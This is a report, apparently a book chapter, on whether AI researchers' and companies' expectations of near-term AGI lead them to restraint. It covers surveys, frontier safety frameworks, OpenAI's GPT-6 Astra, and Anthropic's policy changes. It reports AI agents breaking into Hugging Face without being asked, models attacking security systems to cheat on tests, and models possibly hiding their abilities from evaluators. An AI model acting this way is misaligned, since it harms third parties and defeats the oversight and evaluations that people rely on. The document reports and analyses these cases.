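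Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, made similar use of the episode in a 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which sets Szilard's insight beside Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power the day before. In an experiment within his survey of AI experts, Field randomly assigned participants to read either an excerpt from Russell's essay or one of three other texts: an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-term scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the data could not establish that any of the texts had an effect. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

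### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In spring 2023, two of the most eminent AI researchers said they had been badly wrong about how long human-level AI would take, and both changed what they did.

| | Geoffrey Hinton | Yoshua Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier timeline | 30 to 50 years, or longer | Decades or even centuries |
| Timeline in 2023 | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence | Within a few years or decades |
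| What changed it | The abilities of the newest language models, and a new view of how digital machines learn | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| What he then did | Left Google and began warning the public | Turned his research towards safety, chaired an international report on AI risks, and in 2025 founded a non-profit laboratory |
| What else changed | He was 75 and finding technical work harder; Google and Microsoft had begun to compete over chatbots | Public attention to AI; opinion among his colleagues; worry about his children and grandson |

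Hinton had spent his career building networks loosely modelled on the brain to try to understand it, and he had assumed that better models of the brain would produce better machines. He came to suspect that the machines already learned in a better way than brains do. GPT-4 stored far more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. Identical copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and pool the results, which brains cannot do. This argument lowered his estimate of the difficulty and shortened his timeline. It also raised his estimate of the danger, because it made the machines seem harder to control.

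Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. The newspaper also reported that he no longer paraphrased Oppenheimer's remark about going ahead with whatever is technically sweet, which had been his answer when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous.

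In 2015 a *New Yorker* reporter heard Hinton tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he did the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton already expected harm in 2015 and carried on. The largest change by 2023 was in how soon he expected it, which is decent evidence that the date mattered to him.

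He also gave up fairly little by resigning, because he was about to retire. He said he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering a lot of details. He had made a larger sacrifice in the 1980s, when he left the United States for Canada partly because he did not want Pentagon money for his research. He thought then that human-level AI was very far away, so he evidently did not need to believe it was close to turn down something he thought was wrong.

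Bengio, who was 59, had more to lose because he ran a large institute in Montreal and was among the most cited scientists in the world. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level ability after the leap made by systems such as ChatGPT. He wrote that summer that it had been hard to accept that his own work might be harmful, and he thought his wish to feel good about his research had kept him from taking the arguments seriously earlier. He had heard about the danger for years and paid attention to it when it seemed close.

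Even so, Bengio has kept building AI, though he has declined one line of work in favor of another that he considers safer. His laboratory, LawZero, is trying to develop systems that can make predictions and assess risks without pursuing goals of their own.

Both men revised their estimates before they changed course, as would be expected if the new estimates caused the change. But two people are a small sample, and they are famous because they changed. LeCun had the same training, the same prize and access to the same models in 2023, but he didn't shorten his timeline much or become worried. Many less prominent researchers must also have been surprised by ChatGPT and then worked on the next version.

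### Believing it was possible and building it

The founders of the leading AI companies thought AGI was achievable long before Hinton and Bengio thought it was near. Several of these founders also said AGI might be catastrophic before starting companies to build it.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction would be after human-level AI arrived, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he did not think anyone had a good estimate. His belief that human-level AI might come soon and be very dangerous did not stop him from working on it.

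OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach", and that when it did, it would be important for a leading institution to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They treated uncertainty about timing as a reason to have a laboratory ready, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a reason to stop.

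Sam Altman had set out the underlying reasoning in an email to Elon Musk that May, which later came out in a lawsuit. He thought that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Teller made a very similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in a 1945 letter to Fermi, as did Frisch in defending his memorandum. Each man judged the technology feasible and inferred that rivals would build it whatever he did.

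Altman at least had a real rival, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. But acting on the argument that one company's restraint would achieve little also tends to make it more accurate, because each new laboratory adds a competitor. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because of Google, and in 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who were worried about its approach to safety left and founded Anthropic.

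In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic's founders wrote that AI with very large effects might arrive within the next decade and that nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably safe. They argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers would need to work with such systems. Under this argument, expecting danger soon is a reason to be at the front of the field.

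The same document describes two ways Anthropic held back. It generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay seems sincere, since it let a competitor enter an enormous market first, but it ended soon after OpenAI had shown how much that market was worth.

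Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, explicitly linked secrecy to difficulty. In January 2016 he wrote to his colleagues that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". This resembles Szilard's reasoning about fission research. For the time being, though, Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI did later become more secretive, but this doesn't confirm that danger was the motive, because a company concerned only about competitors would also stop publishing as its results became valuable.

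### What surveys of researchers find

Famous people may be unrepresentative, but surveys give some idea of what ordinary researchers think. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, which has asked people who publish at the main AI conferences nearly the same questions since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

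The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives the later dates as 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Over eight years, the wait until the forecast date fell from 45 years to 18. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the same period in which Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

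Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for tasks. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts does not know why they aren't. A researcher who can honestly answer 2042 or 2098 depending on the question probably does not have a timeline firm enough to base decisions on.

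Researchers have also become more worried. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 people. By the end of 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across that question and two variants of it, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, about the level Fermi called remote.

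The latest survey has some weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and 10% of the recipients replied. The survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish much less at the conferences used to compile the list. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and AI had improved a great deal since they were collected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about its potential.

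The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, so it can check their answers against events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. This is a forecast of AI's effects on society, not of when AGI will arrive.

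Average forecasts hide wide disagreement among experts. In 2025, the institute's experts estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If beliefs about difficulty determined how experts act, experts who disagree this much should behave very differently, and a survey could find out whether they do.

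### Do people who expect AGI soon want to slow down?

Testing whether beliefs about difficulty affect restraint would require comparing support for slowing down among researchers who expect AGI soon and those who expect it late. No survey of AI researchers appears to have published this comparison. AI Impacts could make it with data from its 2023 survey, which asked researchers about timelines and about what speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Roughly a third preferred slower progress, and slightly more preferred faster progress.

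Survey totals don't show whether the researchers who think AGI is close are the same ones who want to slow down. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, which makes 48 people in total. Nearly 40% of the sample, or about 40 people, wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The published figures would be the same whether all of those 40 were among the 48 who think AGI is here or imminent, or none were.

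In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, apparently in the same survey. That does not settle the matter either, since 52 people would still fit among the 55.

Field's survey comes closest to linking beliefs about difficulty with restraint, because he asked when people thought we *should* build AGI, with four options ranging from never to as fast as possible. He did not ask when they expected it to be built. Safety researchers were the group most likely to believe that existing methods could produce AGI. Most of them rejected the idea that AGI is too distant to worry about, and most wanted it "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were the most doubtful that existing methods could produce it, and their preferences were more mixed, with many wanting rapid development.

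We would expect this pattern if believing that dangerous capabilities were near made researchers more cautious, but it rests on very few people. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven researchers answered those questions. Most had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, which selects people already concerned about AI risk.

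Beliefs about whether people can control AI seem to matter more than beliefs about how far away AGI is. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it averaged 1.8. The five statements on Field's map of the most strongly correlated answers concern whether AI will have its own goals, whether we can switch it off and how serious the risks are. The statement about AGI being too far away is not on the map, although Field also describes it as highly correlated with other beliefs. LeCun and Hinton fit this reading, since they disagree most sharply about whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves.

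### Forecasts of automated AI research in 2026

By 2026 many researchers were less interested in AGI in general than in whether and when AI would take over AI research, a possibility Good had raised in 1965. Their forecasts vary with the scenario they are asked about as well as with how optimistic they are.

| Who | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
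| The same researchers | Every occupation is fully automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 81% or more from one quarter of them, 30% or less from another |
| Cybernews's 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% already, 24% within two years |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |

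Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his forecast in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that he came to this view reluctantly because the implications were so large and he was not sure that society was ready. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, according to Lermen (2026). Both men work for companies that would profit if investors believed them, although Clark's reluctance would be unusual in an advertisement.

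Outside the companies, opinion is more divided. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, notes that some observers see the companies' growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites experts and superforecasters who in August 2025 gave only an 8–20% chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that combines hardware with better methods, would triple by 2029. It also cites a more recent comparison by Anthropic, in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous year's models.

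Even fully automating AI research might not make progress accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. Progress can speed up further progress because more capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work on each automated task with the same computers. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Based on recent data, capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the runs.

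That is roughly the chance of success that Oppenheimer's committee gave the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Nearly half of Tadepalli's uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency is improving. The leading companies know much more about this rate than anyone else, so they are best placed to correct the estimate, but they have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The same was true of the people best placed to correct estimates of the critical mass in 1940.

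On 28 September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Clark, Pachocki and more than a dozen others published a paper on what to do about a possible intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their case. Anthropic had reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and because AI systems can be copied, automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more people. Years of progress might then take months, leaving governments little time to react.

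The researchers calling for state control before a possible "intelligence explosion" do not claim that one will happen. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report, they accept that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns to research could prevent it. They want governments to put auditors inside the companies, to have the power to limit the speed of progress and shut down dangerous experiments, and to prepare international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part.

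Hinton and Bengio could sign such a paper without giving anything up. Clark and Pachocki had more to lose because the limits would apply to their own employers, though they signed in a personal capacity and kept their jobs. They are asking for restraint that would bind everyone, which is what Joliot said he would accept in 1939. A company would lose much less under such limits than by stopping alone, and they are also reasonable to want if one thinks rivals are only months behind.

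For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about the remedy, and some thought certain proposals would be worse than the problem. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for themselves. To outsiders, this would look like withholding a dangerous capability, but the purpose could be to use it first.

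Others have seen the same prospect as an opportunity. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Lilian Weng had left the company she co-founded to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI, and that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. Investors showed less interest when the goal seemed decades away.

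Two researchers who thought the danger was close made opposite choices within days of each other that September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce it.

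## AI companies' commitments to stop at a capability threshold

Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano each had to decide what to do once he thought the danger was close. The leading AI companies have tried to make that kind of decision in advance by publishing frontier safety frameworks. A framework names a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that would be dangerous, and states what safeguards the company will add or what work it will stop when a model reaches it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the original idea to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

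A framework is a written rule for stopping work if a model reaches a capability threshold. Arthur Compton had a similar conditional rule in mind when he worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A researcher who expects dangerous AI next year and one who expects it in thirty years can both accept such a rule, because it requires little of either until a model reaches the threshold. Someone still has to judge what the newest model can do.

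### From a threshold to a decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It looks for abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure it. It puts some other worrying abilities, such as acting for long periods without human direction, on a second list, which has no stopping thresholds.

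OpenAI sets two levels for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing it.

To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed it. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. Experts may then probe the model by hand. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including but not limited to the preset scores, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, overseen by a board committee. Outside testers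 can contribute evidence but do not make the decision.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's rule for this level was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself, and had not done so by April 2025.

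### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model later named GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It introduced stricter security for work on Astra, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused only the internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements.

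Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to build a complete attack, in which opening a single file let the model run commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

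OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra soon. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a different test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself. It would first give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the company warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

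The estimate led OpenAI to pause some work, delay the release and restrict access. But it is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, and its announcement of 1 September does not mention a finished version.

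OpenAI's best defence is that the controls it introduced in August were the missing standard, so work that met them could properly continue. If so, OpenAI wrote the standard in a hurry, when it already had a valuable model that needed to meet it, and such a rule restrains a company less than one set beforehand. It would also have been hard to set this standard much earlier. Anthropic deliberately left the upper levels of its first policy largely undefined because it could not say what safeguards would suit models several generations away.

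### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, it said only that it could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous. A simple calculation shows why a company might act on that uncertainty alone.

Suppose that safeguards would cost c, that a dangerous model without them would do harm h, and that the safeguards would prevent all of that harm. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the safeguards are worth having when

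p > c/h

If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, a probability of 1% is enough to justify them. Waiting until the company is 95% sure would make sense only if the harm were barely larger than the cost of preventing it. A long halt costs much more than a filter on the model's answers, so a halt requires a higher probability. If halting would cost a quarter as much as the harm, the probability has to exceed 25%. A company in doubt should therefore add safeguards at a much lower probability than it would require for a halt.

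The record since 2025 mostly fits this. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards. These mainly aim to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and include programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says that in some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. It could do this at reasonable cost and without having to stop developing models.

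In June 2025, as its models approached its High capability threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. After testing a model from November 2025, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it treated a model as having reached that threshold. In both cases, OpenAI prepared for a capability before it had proof of it. This is consistent with its 2025 framework, which calls for extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" the higher Critical threshold as well as with those that have already reached it.

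In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI stopped some of its work because of a doubt about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not separate how much of this was due to the doubt and how much to the response to a break-in the previous month.

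Precaution is less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would convince governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". A company can add safeguards because it is unsure, but a rival that would lose money by doing the same can reasonably ask what the company has shown. Szilard had the same difficulty persuading the British physicists in 1935.

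### When the tests stop working

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do beyond the test. OpenAI also worried that material from the test had been in the model's training data, which could have raised the score. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

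At that point OpenAI relied heavily on experts watching the model attack real software. This method gives better evidence about real attacks than a test score does, but it is slower, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it.

Anthropic has had similar trouble with biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than producing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

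Tests are most informative while models fail them. If a model cannot do the simple parts of an attack, a company can be fairly sure it cannot carry out the whole attack. In April 2025, OpenAI was still saying that its models' limitations had made them safe to release. A company most needs to know what a model can do once the model passes every test, but by then the tests no longer provide that assurance.

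Both companies have tried to allow for this. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on fixed tests and required a positive argument that a model was well short of a threshold. It also doubled the maximum time between full assessments, from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's capability, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from it. If a model seems to be hiding what it can do, OpenAI may assume the highest plausible level of capability.

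A company may also recognise a threshold for automated AI research only after crossing it. One of OpenAI's measures for its Critical threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator". The equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic has to judge whether a model could do this, so it need not wait a year, but the judgement is much less certain than a measurement. OpenAI also names an earlier sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist, though it would have to decide what counts as such an agent.

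### What stopped in 2026, and why

OpenAI described several pauses between July and September 2026. Some overlapped, and some concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The table also includes two cases from Fortune (2026) in which the US government forced companies to hold back.

| When | What stopped or waited | How long | Trigger |
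|---|---|---|---|
| July, right after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Running advanced models in OpenAI's research clusters, where they could execute code or reach the internet | A limited route for running code returned fairly quickly; other work resumed case by case | Incident |
| After the break-in | RL training of OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | Incident; OpenAI also cited the estimate of Astra's abilities |
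| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Much was still waiting on 18 August | Capability estimate |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | Restarted on 28 August | Both, along with a need for more evidence of alignment |
| August | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still waiting on 1 September | Both |
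| August | Parts of Astra's release | Several weeks | Capability estimate |
| Before 29 July | All access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks | Government export controls |
| Before 29 July | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A delay, then restricted tiers | Officials' estimate of its capabilities |

OpenAI stopped the most work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its rule requiring a halt to development did not apply to those agents, because it had not yet classed any model as Critical. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The threshold was therefore too high, or in the wrong place, to prevent the break-in.

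The pauses that followed from the estimate alone were narrower. They applied only to Astra, and work could resume as soon as it met the new requirements. That is how the framework should work. There is also fairly good evidence that the estimate caused the restraint, since OpenAI changed its conduct the day after it changed its conclusion and applied the new controls most strictly to Astra.

The two triggers partly overlap, because the break-in was also evidence of what the models could do. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at cyberattacks, and after July it also knew that they would carry one out against a real company without being asked. This changed its view of how the models behaved at least as much as its view of their skill.

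OpenAI held back the largest run partly because it wanted to run smaller experiments first and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model did what people intended and accepted their oversight. A company could be certain about what a model can do and still stop because it lacks such evidence about how the model behaves.

The companies in the last two rows of the table did not choose to hold back, so these cases are not examples of restraint, but they show that officials also act on capability estimates. The government restricted GPT-5.6 after deciding that the model could do much the same things as the Anthropic models the government had already restricted, so an estimate about one company's model affected a competitor's.

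### Anthropic's condition about a lead

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

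The new policy contains two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors.

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

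Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic most fears, or if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are. Uncertainty about whether its models were dangerous led Anthropic to add safeguards, but it has not promised to wait when it is unsure whether a rival is near. Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly about Germany.

OpenAI has had a clause about rivals since at least April 2025, but uncertainty has the opposite effect there, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it does not know what a rival has done. It may relax them only after rigorously confirming that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

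Anthropic's main argument for the new policy is that the danger depends on every developer's models. If one developer paused and the others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the case in the earlier two-team calculation where a rival will probably succeed anyway, so stopping achieves little. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but it changed its policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

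Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said that it could not always tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards its old policy implied for more powerful models. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

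The old policy may also have discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a higher capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists this among the justifications for the change, since reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A commitment that makes restraint depend on an estimate of capabilities can therefore bias that estimate.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of its policy. PC Gamer reported that the company had dropped its core commitment, and quoted its original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so changing it broke no rule, but people had good reason to read the original statement as a promise. If a company can withdraw a promise to stop when stopping begins to look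 expensive, the promise is weak evidence of what it will do when a threshold is near.

The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to let outside experts review it. Anthropic also now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. In April 2026 it reported that it had started a set of ambitious security research projects, as planned. These measures let outsiders see more of what the company is doing, but they do not oblige it to stop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

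OpenAI's pauses that summer are some evidence against the strongest form of Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI held back its largest planned training run without first getting a promise from anyone else. But it did so for only a few weeks, just after an embarrassing break-in, and a company that can pause for that long may be unable to pause for a year.

### Asking everyone to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for a way to slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted and endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

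The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Because they believed the danger might be near, they wanted the option of slowing down later. They thought that industry and governments might need more time and had no way to get it. According to Mowshowitz, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy, since it committed neither company to any delay.

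Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement among AI developers that progress might soon have to slow but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

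Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that month. Earlier in the year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had complained that political institutions were far too slow for a technology that had learned to write most of the code at major AI companies within four years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the companies themselves had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors.

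The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also thought agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack but were more powerful could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to improve alignment.

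This is fairly direct testimony that a shorter timeline made Amodei want restraint. He had run the same company for years, with the same commercial reasons to go fast, and he asked for a slowdown after his estimate changed. But the break-in happened at the same time, so his account does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was following its own safety rules. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not by itself slow development.

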